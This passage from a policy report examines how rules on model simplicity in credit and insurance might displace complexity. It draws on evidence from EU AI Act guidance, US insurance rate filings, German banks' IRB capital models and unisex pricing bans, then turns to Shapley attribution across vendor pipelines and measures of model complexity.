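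Fraud and credit risk overlap. In the draft, creditworthiness includes a person's willingness to pay as well as their ability, and someone who borrows without intending to repay is both unwilling to pay and a fraudster. Lenders can't observe intentions, so some treat a borrower who misses the first payment as a likely fraud. A model trained on that label is called a fraud model but predicts a kind of default. Under paragraph 307, the exception applies if fraud detection is the main intended use. But under paragraph 324, in the passage on capital models, a single credit-scoring purpose makes a system high-risk, whatever its main purpose.

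If the lender in the example were in the EU and offered no second look, it might have no high-risk system. The fraud exception would cover the filter that removed 200 people, and on the banks' reading of the definition of AI, the scorecard that led to the other 160 exclusions would not be AI. If these readings of the exception and the definition both hold, the lender could turn away 360 of 1,000 people, more than half of them with machine learning, outside the part of the Act written for credit decisions. Data protection law could still oblige it to explain an automated refusal.

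Capital models raise the same difficulty. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an AI system is typically not high-risk under the draft if a bank uses it only to calculate capital for its loans to individuals. If the bank also uses the system to score applicants, it is high-risk. The European Commission says that banks' duty to use their IRB ratings in credit decisions does not by itself make a capital model high-risk.

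In paragraph 325, the Commission describes a bank whose credit-scoring system takes the IRB system as an input. Only the credit-scoring system is then high-risk. A bank could therefore move complexity into its IRB capital model by using boosted trees there and feeding their output to a logistic regression that makes the lending decisions. The trees would be exempt as a capital model, and the regression would fall outside the AI Act if it was not AI. The bank would have to persuade the authorities that these were two systems, which the Commission leaves to a case-by-case assessment. The trees would also still need a banking supervisor's approval. DLA Piper welcomes the clarifications but doubts that they will resolve many of the financial sector's difficulties.

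A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission warns that a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by ruling out high-risk uses in the small print if the rest of its material promotes them. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the claim, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A provider that relies on the fraud exception does not have this duty to register, because the duty covers exempted systems within a listed use, and the fraud exception places a system outside the list.

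Another of the Act's duties could provide information about the stages around the score. Lenders that use high-risk credit scoring will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights and, as part of that assessment, describe the process in which they use the system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. If the template required lenders to report how many applicants each stage removes, it would produce the missing figures on fraud filters, but only from lenders that accept they have a high-risk system.

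## What firms did when regulators restricted models in insurance and bank capital

No published study seems to test for displacement by comparing lenders before and after a simplicity rule, or with and without one, although such a study could exist in literature that is hard to search. Blattner and colleagues showed how a rule could change scores, but no lender in their data had to respond to one.

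There are also few suitable rules to study. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, long before boosted trees existed, so there is no useful earlier period for comparison. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), lenders in Kenya, Rwanda, Nigeria and South Africa must keep a record of the grounds for automated credit decisions, but no rule in these countries says which kind of interpretable model to use. Comparing these countries with others might show the effect of requiring documentation, but not the effect of limiting the final model.

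European supervisors press harder for explainable capital models, and Hurlin and Pérignon (2023) wrote in *Machine Learning and IRB Capital Requirements* that banks still rarely used machine learning in these models. This low use does not show whether banks compensated with more complicated features. Large banks reported building more machine-made features where the rules were looser, which suggests that they did not.

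Insurers and banks have faced other restrictions on their models, and some of these did produce before-and-after evidence.

### Why American insurers file linear models

American car and home insurers have to show state regulators how they set their prices. *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (Demirci, 2022) describes these rate filings, which often run to thousands of pages. An insurer lists its rating factors, assigns a number to each value a factor can take, and gives the formula that combines the numbers. Each number, called a relativity, usually acts as a multiplier. If the base premium is $800 and the relativities are 1.5 for the driver's age and 0.9 for the car, the driver pays $1,080.

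A generalised linear model (GLM) produces such a table directly. GLMs are a family of models that includes logistic regression. For insurance claims, the usual version is

$$\ln \mathrm{E}[\text{claims}] = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

so each weight $w$ turns into a multiplier, $e^{w}$.

Regulators also know how to check GLMs. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2025), the association of state regulators, reprints its white paper on predictive models in a draft manual for reviewing them. Most predictive models in personal car and home insurance are GLMs, and the white paper concentrates on them because many regulators already have experience with them. Many state insurance departments have no actuary of their own, and some must respond to a filing within about 30 days. The manual's checklist of what insurers should submit covered only GLMs, with checklists for other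 models to follow. NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* (2024) had already added guidance for GLMs fitted with penalties such as the lasso.

None of this forbids boosted trees, and NAIC's guidance cannot change the legal standard for approving rates, but an insurer that files an unfamiliar model can expect more questions. A preference for simplicity may matter too. United Policyholders' *Regulators and the Predictive Modeling Challenge* reports a conference-session poll in which respondents often ranked parsimony (few variables and assumptions) above accuracy.

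"Simple" is a relative term here. Insurers used to analyse one rating factor at a time, and NAIC's white paper treats the GLM as a newer, more complicated method whose results are hard to explain to a customer.

A GLM can use another model's output as a single factor. The Nevada Division of Insurance writes in *A Regulatory Vantage Point* that most of the predictive models it reviews are credit-based insurance scores, which use a person's credit file to predict their insurance claims. It also reviews location models built on geographic and demographic data, models of driving behaviour, and catastrophe models.

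An insurer that prices by territory can't reliably estimate a separate weight for each of several thousand postcodes, because many contain only a handful of its customers. Instead, it scores the postcodes with another method and sorts them into, say, 20 groups. The filed table then has 20 readable lines, but it doesn't show why the earlier model put a postcode in group 14. Insurers can group car models the same way. The grouping method could be machine learning or an average of past claims, and these regulators' documents do not establish how often insurers use each.

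The documents also give little reason to think that the preference for GLMs caused insurers to use such inputs. According to *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review*, a post from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, insurers had been filing price tiers based on credit scores for more than two decades when NAIC was drafting its white paper. These inputs do not reliably escape review either. Nevada regulators must see a model before they can approve it, and R Street complained that Maine had begun demanding details of credit-based models that insurers had never had to disclose. NAIC reserves its limited review time for the 20 largest insurance groups and for vendors that operate in at least ten states.

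Lenders do not file their scorecards for approval in this way, so a credit regulator would see less of a vendor's model than Nevada does. But insurance filings could support the study that lending lacks, because insurers file in many states and the states differ in what they accept. If one state began to approve boosted trees, a researcher could check whether insurers simplified their territory groups and vendor inputs there but not in other states.

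### Turning boosted trees into a price table

Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020) argue in *When stakes are high* that competition pushes firms towards black-box models while regulation requires transparency. They offer insurers a way to use a complex model during development and still file a table.

They first train boosted trees to predict how many claims each policyholder will make. They then set one feature to the same value for everybody, such as a vehicle age of three years, leave the other features as they are, and average the predictions. Repeating this for every vehicle age gives a curve, called the partial dependence, that shows how predicted claims change with vehicle age.

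Next, an algorithm merges values at which the curve has a similar height. Write $z_q$ for the height at value $q$, $w_q$ for the share of policyholders with that value, and $\tilde z_q$ for the average height in the group to which the value belongs. The algorithm chooses the number of groups $k$ that minimises

$$\sum_q w_q(z_q - \tilde z_q)^2 + \lambda \log k.$$

The first term penalises a poor fit to the curve and the second penalises having many groups. If one group is enough, the feature drops out of the model. The procedure groups the strongest interactions between pairs of features in the same way. Finally, Henckaerts and colleagues fit a GLM to the grouped features, using the actual claims rather than the trees' predictions, so the final model works without the trees.

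For a portfolio of about 184,000 drivers, the result is short enough to work through by hand. These lines price a young man in the riskiest region who has agreed to drive no more than 8,000 kilometres:

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| Base: older man, middling region, no distance limit | 0.091 claims a year |
| Young driver | × 1.09 |
| Limit of 8,000 km | × 0.47 |
| Riskiest region | × 1.26 |
| Low distance limit in the riskiest region | × 0.92 |
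| Expected claims | 0.054 a year |

Henckaerts and colleagues tested the method on six motor insurance portfolios. They measured accuracy with the Poisson deviance, which is higher when predicted claim counts fit the actual counts worse. The table's deviance was on average 0.64 per cent higher than that of the boosted trees, ranging from 0.03 to 1.80 per cent. The deviance was 4.79 per cent higher than the trees' for a linear model trained to imitate them, and 1.97 per cent higher for a small decision tree.

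Individual prices can change a lot even when the loss is only 0.64 per cent, because most of the deviance comes from luck in which drivers crash. On a Belgian portfolio where the loss was 0.49 per cent, the researchers compared predictions for three made-up drivers. For the riskiest driver, the trees predicted 0.285 claims a year and the table predicted 0.386, which is 36 per cent more. For the safest, the table's prediction was 18 per cent lower than the trees'.

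Henckaerts and colleagues do not mention holding out data for these tests, so the loss might differ for new customers. They also did not compare their table with one an experienced actuary had built without boosted trees, so it is unclear how much the trees contributed. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) has since applied the approach to neural networks and compared the resulting tables with GLMs built in the ordinary way.

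The grouping is all that remains of the boosted trees. In one portfolio, the method reduced 41 vehicle makes to 11 groups and put Mazda and Jeep together as the riskiest. An examiner can see that group and check it against the claims, but could not do the same with an entry in an embedding. The method would transfer easily to consumer credit, because logistic regression is a GLM and the groups are bins. But it is a proposal, and the paper does not show that insurers file tables made this way.

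### German banks and their approved models

A study of German banks provides much stronger causal evidence, though about a different kind of rule. From 2007, these banks could apply to use IRB models, and a lower predicted probability of default then reduced the capital they had to hold. The rule gave banks a financial stake in the model's output without restricting the model's form.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 large ones chose the new model-based approach. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under approved models and others whose models were still awaiting approval. The bank had to predict default for both, but only predictions for the loans under approved models affected its capital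 requirements.

This let Behn and colleagues compare different banks' predictions for the same firm in the same year, so neither the recession nor anything else about the firm could explain a difference. If a firm borrows from two banks and only one has an approved model for its loan, both banks should still estimate about the same chance that the firm defaults within a year. Behn and colleagues found that predictions under approved models were 22 to 29 per cent lower. Where one bank predicted a 1 per cent chance of default, the bank with capital at stake would typically have predicted between 0.71 and 0.78 per cent.

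The approved models' lower predictions were also wrong, as defaults exceeded them every year from 2008 to 2012. The average prediction was 1.8 per cent, while actual default rates ranged from 2.1 to 3.0 per cent. For loans whose models were still awaiting approval, the predictions were about right in 2008 and slightly too high after that. Behn and colleagues estimate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under approved models, an increase of 76 per cent.

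Several patterns suggest that the shortfall was deliberate. It was largest for the safest firms, where a small reduction in the prediction saves the most capital. Banks short of capital predicted lower default rates for the same firm than better-capitalised banks did. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under approved models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than the models predicted.

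However, when a loan moved to an approved model, its predicted default rate did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have simply marked down their existing predictions. The problem was worse in new lending. Defaults exceeded predictions by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

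Supervisors had approved the better models first, and these separated defaulters from repayers better than the models still awaiting approval. An examiner who looked only at a ranking measure such as AUC would therefore have preferred the approved models, which understated risk.

The study is good evidence of strategic modelling, though Behn and colleagues call this only the most natural interpretation and accept that there are others. It is not evidence of displacement, because the loan register contains predictions but not the formulas or features behind them, and the researchers write that their paper is not about model complexity. A bank could have understated risk without adding any complexity. For example, lowering the constant in a logistic regression by 0.3 reduces small default probabilities by about 26 per cent, well within the range they found, and leaves every weight as readable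 as before.

The result supports the suspicion that consumer lenders will adapt to a rule when a supervisor can't easily check their work. It is weaker evidence of how they would adapt to a rule on the form of the final model. The loans were large business loans, whose models can include judgements about a firm's management, and the banks gained from a lower risk estimate. Behn and colleagues favour simpler capital rules that leave banks less discretion, but such rules wouldn't necessarily make models simpler. If a bank's capital requirement didn't depend on its model, the bank could make the model as complicated as it liked, but wouldn't save any capital by doing so.

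### Car insurance after the ban on pricing by sex

In March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the Test-Achats case, brought by a Belgian consumer association. The ruling ended an exemption that had allowed insurers to use sex as a pricing input and charge men and women different prices. The change applied to new contracts from 21 December 2012 (Schmeiser et al., *Unisex Insurance Pricing*).

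The difference between men's and women's premiums had been large for young drivers, because young men make more and bigger claims. On the day of the ruling, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011) quoted average British premiums of £2,976 for men aged 17 to 20 and £1,694 for women of the same age. Across all ages, men paid an average of £728 and women £655.

*'Equality' in insurance pricing* (2013) compared the three most competitive quotes for one typical driver and car in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom in early and late December 2012. It was written by Oxera, an economics consultancy that had earlier studied the ban for an insurance trade body. Young women paid more in all three countries after the ban, and most of the new prices lay between the old prices for men and women. Slow trends had little time to affect prices in those few weeks, but insurers may have repriced for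 other reasons at the end of the year. In Italy, prices rose for both sexes.

A larger set of British quotes showed a similar change. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported an analysis by the comparison site MoneySupermarket. Quotes for women aged 17 to 19 rose by £231, or 22.1 per cent, while quotes for men of that age fell by £184, or 11.2 per cent. If the pound and percentage changes for each sex refer to the same average, the gap between men's and women's quotes shrank from about £600 to £180.

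Later effects are harder to measure. WhichCar, an Australian motoring site, reports that British men paid £27 more than women before the ruling and £101 more within five years, and says insurers looked more closely at jobs and vehicles. But measured from the £73 gap in the actuaries' figures, the increase would be 38 per cent instead of almost fourfold. Other changes also affect premiums, such as Britain's reform of injury claims in April 2013, and the comparison doesn't account for men and women driving different cars.

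People in the industry disagreed about whether insurers turned to proxies for a driver's sex after the ban. In Actuarial Post's *‘Unfair' insurance Christmas present from EU*, the director of AA Insurance said the ruling had led insurers to reassess how they used age, occupation, postcode and car model. In Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, the rating agency Fitch rejected the suspicion that occupation was a proxy. It pointed out that insurers had used occupation before the ban, and that in a 2011 survey ship pilots, mostly men, had lower quotes than nurses, mostly women. Both accounts could be true, because insurers that can no longer use sex can still give more weight to a feature they already used.

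This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose the expected cost of claims is

$$\text{cost} = a + b \times \text{engine power} + c \times \text{male},$$

and men tend to drive more powerful cars, so that the probability of a driver being male is $d + e \times \text{engine power}$. If the insurer deletes sex and refits the model, it gets

$$\text{cost} = (a + cd) + (b + ce) \times \text{engine power}.$$

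In an invented example, a car insurer adds €2 to the premium for each kilowatt of engine power and €200 if the driver is male. Each extra kilowatt raises the chance that the driver is male by half a percentage point. After a ban on using sex in pricing, the charge per kilowatt rises from €2 to €3, so a woman with a powerful car pays part of the old surcharge for men.

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, looked for this effect in about 37,700 contracts from one German insurer. Men aged 21 to 25 in the sample drove cars averaging 78 kilowatts, compared with 59 for women of that age. Deleting sex from a model of the insurer's prices produced proxy effects for young and old drivers, particularly young women, but almost none for everyone else. The contracts date from 2011, so this is only a prediction of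 what insurers would do.

The paper also tests a remedy that Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011. The insurer fits the model with sex included, keeps the weight of €2 on engine power, and charges everyone the average of the male and female amounts. This prevents other features from standing in for sex, but it predicts claims slightly less well and requires the insurer to collect the information it is not allowed to use. The European Commission's guidelines did not require this method, and insurers could keep using a feature correlated with sex if it was a risk factor in its own right.

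### What changed in the formulas in California

Demirci studied a later ban, in California, which barred insurers from using sex to price car insurance from 1 January 2019. Unlike the European studies, this one has the insurers' actual pricing tables from before and after the ban.

To separate the ban's effect on prices from other trends, Demirci used a household spending survey and compared the change in the gap between young men and women with the change among older drivers, for whom sex had hardly mattered. The ban reduced a gap of about 13 per cent by about 6 points. A comparison with young drivers in states that still allowed pricing by sex gave a fall of 4 points. (The introduction to this preliminary draft reports a fall of 8 points, which its tables do not support.)

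Demirci then identified vehicles that young men were especially likely to drive, such as certain pickup trucks, and looked up their relativities in the filings. Before the ban, insurers rated these vehicles about 7 per cent riskier than neutral vehicles, which young men were no more likely to drive than other people. After the ban, the difference rose to about 14 per cent. In the survey, pickup owners' premiums rose by about 9 per cent relative to other Californians', whatever the owner's age or sex. Premiums for neutral vehicles did not change significantly, and neither did the extra amount that single people paid.

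The evidence on vehicles is weaker than the evidence on the gap between men and women, because it compares Californian vehicles before and after the ban without using another state as a comparison. Pickups might have become more expensive to insure for another reason, such as repair costs. Still, the weights in the filings moved in the direction the algebra predicts.

American lenders may not use sex or race, so proxies are a familiar problem in credit. But the insurance bans removed an input and left insurers free to choose the form of their models. Weight moved to existing features, and the formulas did not need to become more complicated.

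Telematics, which uses a device in the car to record braking, cornering and the time and place of each journey, looks more like displacement. Oxera argues that the European ban made it more worthwhile, because a careful young woman who could no longer get a low price by stating her sex could get one by showing how she drove. If so, the ban led insurers to replace a binary input with a stream of sensor data. But Oxera gives no figures that separate this effect from that of the falling cost of the technology. A lender that had to drop a simple but objectionable input might similarly turn to bank transaction data.

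A ban on complex final models would work differently from a ban on an input. When an insurer removes sex from its model, refitting automatically shifts the weight to other features. But refitting can't restore the nonlinear effects and interactions a lender loses by replacing boosted trees with a logistic regression. Somebody has to build bins, flags or scores that contain them, and the lender's development records should show when they did it.

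## Explaining and measuring the whole pipeline

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan and gives "cash-flow score too low" as the reason. The lender's scorecard includes a vendor's cash-flow score, and she lost more points on it than on any other item, so the reason is correct for the final model. But she can't tell from that reason whether to spend less, keep more money in her account or report a mistake.

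### From a reason code back to a transaction

In this invented case, she works shifts for two employers and earns a steady $2,600 a month in total. One employer pays her through an app, and the vendor's software mistakes those payments for transfers between her own accounts. It counts only the other wage, which ranges from $1,400 to $2,200 depending on which employer gave her more shifts. Her income therefore seems to vary a lot, and her score is low.

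To find the mistake, she would need to know that income variation lowered her score, how the vendor calculates it, and which payments the vendor counted as income. "Income varies too much from month to month" would be a better reason to give her, because she knows it is false. But she would still need to see the list of payments to show where the error was.

An American lender that gave her only the original reason would be taking a legal risk. FinRegLab notes that if a reason is too vague for someone to tell whether an error has occurred, examiners are also likely to find that it breaks the rules. "Number of credit lines" could mean too few or too many, so some lenders write a separate reason for each. But more detail isn't always better. "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps people spot an error, but it might lead some to pay their mortgage before their other debts, even though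 falling behind on those would have hurt them about as much.

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, name the properties that a feature may need. A readable feature avoids codes that the user doesn't know. An understandable one refers to something in the world that the user can reason about, and a meaningful one is connected to the outcome in a way the user finds believable. A feature is trackable if people can link its value to the raw data behind it, and simulatable if they can also recalculate the value.

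Income variation is readable and, for most people, understandable and meaningful. It is trackable only if the vendor shows the payments behind it, and simulatable only if the vendor also gives the formula. An entry in an embedding has almost none of these properties, although a lender could list the transactions that went into it.

The list comes from five projects. In one, social workers screened reports of child abuse with the help of a linear regression on more than 400 hand-made features. Most of their confusion came from the features rather than the model. One expert could not believe that a missing date of birth for both parents lowered the risk to a child. Zytek and colleagues worked mostly with professionals, and applicants refused credit may need more help than those professionals did.

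### Attribution across several firms

Lenders with complex models increasingly use Shapley values, estimated with SHAP, to find the reasons they give in adverse action notices. Some used to fit a linear copy of the model and explain that instead, but FinRegLab reports that practitioners now widely consider such copies too inaccurate for notices. This is also a reason not to use copies like BBVA's for notices.

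A Shapley value compares an applicant $x$ with another person $b$, called the baseline. Write $v(T)$ for the model's output when the features in the set $T$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. With $m$ features, the value for feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{P}\big[v(T_P \cup \{j\}) - v(T_P)\big],$$

where $P$ runs through every order of the features and $T_P$ contains those that come before $j$. The values always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the whole difference between the two people.

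For the lender where only the combination of high card use and a young account was risky, an applicant with both has log-odds of default 2.51 higher than someone with low use and an old account. Changing either feature alone has no effect, so whichever changes second gets the full 2.51. Averaging over both orders gives each feature half.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend this to a chain of models that belong to different firms. (This is a different Chen from Rudin's co-author.) Suppose the woman has a cash-flow score of 580 and the baseline applicant has 660. The scorecard gives half a point for each point of cash-flow score, so the difference costs her 40 points. The lender sends that figure to the vendor, which divides the 80-point difference in its own score among its attributes and scales the results:

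$$\psi_j = \phi_j(S)\times\frac{\psi_S}{S(x)-S(b)}.$$

Here $\phi_j(S)$ is attribute $j$'s share of the difference in the vendor's score, and $\psi_S$ is what that difference did to the lender's score.

| Attribute | Effect on cash-flow score | Effect on lender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Income variation | −50 | −25 |
| Overdrafts | −40 | −20 |
| Average balance | +10 | +5 |
| Total | −80 | −40 |

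The firms repeat this for many baseline applicants and average the results. If an attribute also has its own line on the lender's scorecard, the lender adds the two effects. In the earlier example, card use took off 10 points on its own line and 15 more through the bureau score, so the lender would now count all 25.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on the FICO home-equity data. They divided the features into three groups to imitate a fraud-score vendor, a credit-score vendor and a bank. Boosted trees produced the fraud score and a neural network produced the credit score. The bank's final model, another set of boosted trees, combined the two scores with the bank's own features and reached an AUC of 0.681.

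Explaining the bank's model alone showed mainly that the fraud and credit scores mattered a lot. Passing the attributions back to the scores' own inputs showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since the last delinquency. To check the results, the researchers hid the five features with the largest attributions and measured how far the predictions moved. Their method did about as well as the best methods that need access to every model, and was several orders of magnitude faster.

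A low number of months since the last delinquency counted in an applicant's favour, probably because the dataset records people with no delinquencies as −7, which puts the best payers at the bottom of the scale. A lender that turned this attribution directly into a reason code might tell someone that too much time had passed since their last missed payment.

No real vendor took part in the test. In practice, the lender would have to disclose how much the vendor's score affected each applicant, and the vendor would have to return an attribution for each of its attributes. Neither would have to reveal its model. But both must use the same baseline applicants, so the vendor needs their records too, and the lender may have to identify them to the vendor.

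The attributions can also reveal more about a vendor's model than the vendor would like. If the score is a sum of curves, each attribution is the difference between two points on one curve. A lender that also buys the attributes could reconstruct the curves after enough applications. A vendor might therefore insist on returning only the few largest attributions.

The scaling rule gives exact Shapley values when the final model awards a fixed number of points per point of vendor score (unless the two people's scores are equal, in which case it gives zero). But most scorecards use bins, and the rule can then be far off. Suppose a scorecard deducts 30 points for any cash-flow score below 600, and the applicant has 599 while the baseline has 601. The vendor adds up attributes to get this score, and compared with the baseline, income variation lowered the applicant's score by 50 points and a higher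 balance raised it by 48. The scaling factor is 30/2, or 15, so the method reports a loss of 750 points for income variation and a gain of 720 for the balance, although the scorecard deducted only 30 points for the cash-flow score. The exact Shapley values are a loss of 30 for income variation and zero for the balance.

Averaging over many baselines reduces such errors but does not remove them. Chen and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee the properties that make exact Shapley values attractive. They suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may be more suitable for high-stakes decisions, but they consider neither feasible when the scores are proprietary.

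*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that even exact calculation can give one model several sets of Shapley values, depending on how the method uses the model, the training data and the context. Exact calculation also takes more computation as features are added, because each new feature doubles the number of feature combinations (*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, 2020). The 22 features in the home-equity test give 4.2 million combinations.

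### How well the tools work

FinRegLab arranged an independent test of such tools with two Stanford economists, Blattner and Spiess. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) covers tools from seven companies and several open-source ones. The test models, trained on American credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017, ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features.

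Each tool identified the features that had most hurt a rejected applicant. The researchers then improved the applicant's values for those features and measured how far the predicted risk fell. If a tool is useful, the risk should fall further than it would after improving features picked at random or features closely correlated with the ones the tool identified. Some tools passed both tests, but others did no better than random choice. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models.

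The reliable tools also gave conflicting results more often for complex models, which might use 30-day, 60-day and 90-day mortgage delinquencies as separate features. Most of these conflicts disappeared when Blattner and Spiess grouped related features into categories such as "mortgage delinquency". This suggests lenders should explain groups of features rather than single ones, although FinRegLab warns that careless grouping can obscure how the model works.

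Because the data provider had masked many feature names, the researchers could not test the wording of actual reason codes. They had no record of the true causes of each prediction, so they could only compare tools with each other and with simple benchmarks. They also did not trace attributions through a vendor's score to raw records, so a tool could pass their tests and still give "cash-flow score too low" as a reason.

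### Measuring complexity from raw data to score

An attribution shows which inputs mattered but not how complicated the calculation was. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) illustrates this with the function $x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4$. SHAP gives $x_1$ and $x_3$ equal importance, although $x_1$ acts alone and the effect of $x_3$ depends on two other inputs.

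Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, propose three measures that work for any model. They split its output into an average, a separate curve for each input, and a remainder that contains all the interactions:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + IA(x).$$

(Similar decompositions underlie partial dependence curves and a common form of SHAP, according to *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026).)

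The number of inputs used comes from a simple experiment. The auditor takes a sample of applicants, replaces one input with values from other people, and checks whether any score changes. Interaction strength is the share of the variation in scores that the separate curves miss:

$$IAS = \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - f_0 - \sum_j f_j(x_{ij})\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - f_0\big)^2}.$$

It is zero for any model that only adds up separate effects. The third measure, main effect complexity, is the average number of parameters needed to approximate each curve with straight segments, giving more weight to the curves that move the score most. A straight line counts as 1.

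These measures can distinguish between models that predict equally well. In one of Molnar and colleagues' tests, a random forest and a support vector machine (which can also fit curves and interactions) predicted the age of shellfish with the same error. But the forest had an interaction strength of 0.30 and a main effect complexity of 1.7, compared with 0.12 and 1.0 for the support vector machine.

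An auditor could apply the measures twice, once to the final model and its features and once to the whole pipeline and the raw records. Both measurements should use log-odds, because converting log-odds to a probability creates interactions even in a plain logistic regression. For the lender that combined high card use and a young account into a single flag, the final model has one input and no interactions. If the four combinations of card use and account age are equally common, the whole pipeline has two inputs and an interaction strength of one third.

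That gap shows where the complexity is, not why it is there. To detect displacement, the auditor needs measurements from before and after a rule on final models. In these invented figures, a lender starts with boosted trees on 60 raw inputs:

| | Final model: inputs | Final model: interaction strength | Pipeline: raw inputs | Pipeline: interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 60 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.30 |
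| After, if the lender simplifies | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| After, if complexity moves | 12 | 0 | 60 | 0.28 |

A comparison with similar lenders outside the rule would show whether they had made the same change anyway.

Molnar and colleagues suggest using the input-swapping test on complex pipelines and on models that outsiders can only query. A vendor could therefore let a supervisor submit altered records without handing over its formula. The measures assume a fixed list of inputs, though, and the number of transactions varies from one bank account to another. Small samples can also miss rare effects. If an input matters to one applicant in a thousand, a sample of 500 applicants will include none of those affected about 60 per cent of the time.

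A high figure doesn't always mean a pipeline is harder to understand. A debt-to-income ratio adds an interaction, because the effect of another $100 of debt depends on income, but most people find the ratio easier to understand than the two raw amounts. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) count a model's inputs, the pairs of inputs that interact, and the inputs that don't consistently raise or consistently lower the prediction. They warn that a model with low counts can still be complex. Their training method searches for accurate models at different levels of each count, so a lender could see how much accuracy it would lose by setting a given limit.

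### A readable part and a neural remainder

Another approach lets the final model be partly unreadable but measures how much. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, add the output of a neural network to an ordinary logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta\cdot x + d(z).$$

Here $d(z)$ is the neural remainder, whose inputs $z$ can be the same features as $x$ or different data. Without a further condition, the network could learn effects that belong in the readable weights. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes how the remainder in such models can fit the outcomes so quickly that the readable part stops learning, and recommends training the readable part on its own. findr trains both parts together but removes from the network's internal features anything a weighted sum of $x$ could reproduce.

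Three diagnostics then show how far the readable part can be trusted. The first is the share of the variation in log-odds that it accounts for. The second is how often its decision would differ from the full model's. The third is how often a change that should raise risk, according to a readable weight, lowers it in the full model.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues tested findr on eight public credit datasets. In six of them it did about as well as logistic regression, and the readable part supplied 75 to 98 per cent of the variation. The other two were different:

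| | Taiwan credit cards | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, logistic regression | 0.722 | 0.669 |
| AUC, neural network | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| AUC, findr | 0.774 | 0.850 |
| Readable share of variation | 53% | 40% |
| Different decisions | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| Wrong direction, worst feature | 47% | 22% |

For one feature in the Taiwan data, a reason code based on the readable weight would have pointed in the wrong direction for nearly half of the borrowers. The figures probably understate how often the two versions would lead to different decisions, because the researchers counted a refusal only when the predicted chance of default was at least 50 per cent, and lenders refuse people at much lower risks. In a British dataset where 4 per cent of borrowers defaulted, the two versions never led to different decisions, perhaps because hardly anyone's predicted risk reached 50 per cent.

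Poretschkin and Naeven appear to have used Give Me Some Credit, the dataset with the large gain, and their binned scorecards reached AUCs of about 0.85 without a neural network. Much of what findr put in its remainder there may therefore have been curves that a points table could show. Medina-Olivares and colleagues note that a richer readable part, such as a sum of curves, could replace the linear one.

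findr has the same blind spot as a rule on final models. If $x$ includes a vendor's black-box score, the readable part can supply nearly all the variation while nobody can read the score. The diagnostics are only as good as the features, so a supervisor would have to calculate them from raw records.

### Three ways to regulate the pipeline

A regulator could limit the features as well as the final model, for example by requiring every input to be simulatable. A lender could not then comply by adding a logistic regression to the end of a set of boosted trees, because no applicant could recalculate the regression's input. The rule would also exclude embeddings and any vendor score with a secret formula. SCHUFA's twelve-criterion score shows that a bureau can publish a calculation people can follow, but a vendor whose main asset is its formula would lose a good deal by publishing it.

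In simulations that FinRegLab cites, machine learning raised approvals by up to 4 per cent, or roughly two million extra card accounts at 2023 levels. Applicants would lose part of that gain under a strict limit on features, though perhaps not much where bins and ratios work nearly as well. Supervisors would also have to review features one by one, which is slow when a lender has 1,800 of them. A numerical cap on the pipeline's inputs and interactions would be quicker to check, but even the debt-to-income ratio would count towards it.

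A supervisor can test outcomes without judging features by running applicants' records through the whole pipeline and checking accuracy, gaps between groups or losses in a simulated recession. Moving complexity from one step to another does not change the results. Blattner and Spiess found that dropping the few features that contributed most to racial disparities barely improved fairness and made predictions much worse. Automated searches through many alternative models did better on both. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) points out that these searches did not depend on explaining the model first.

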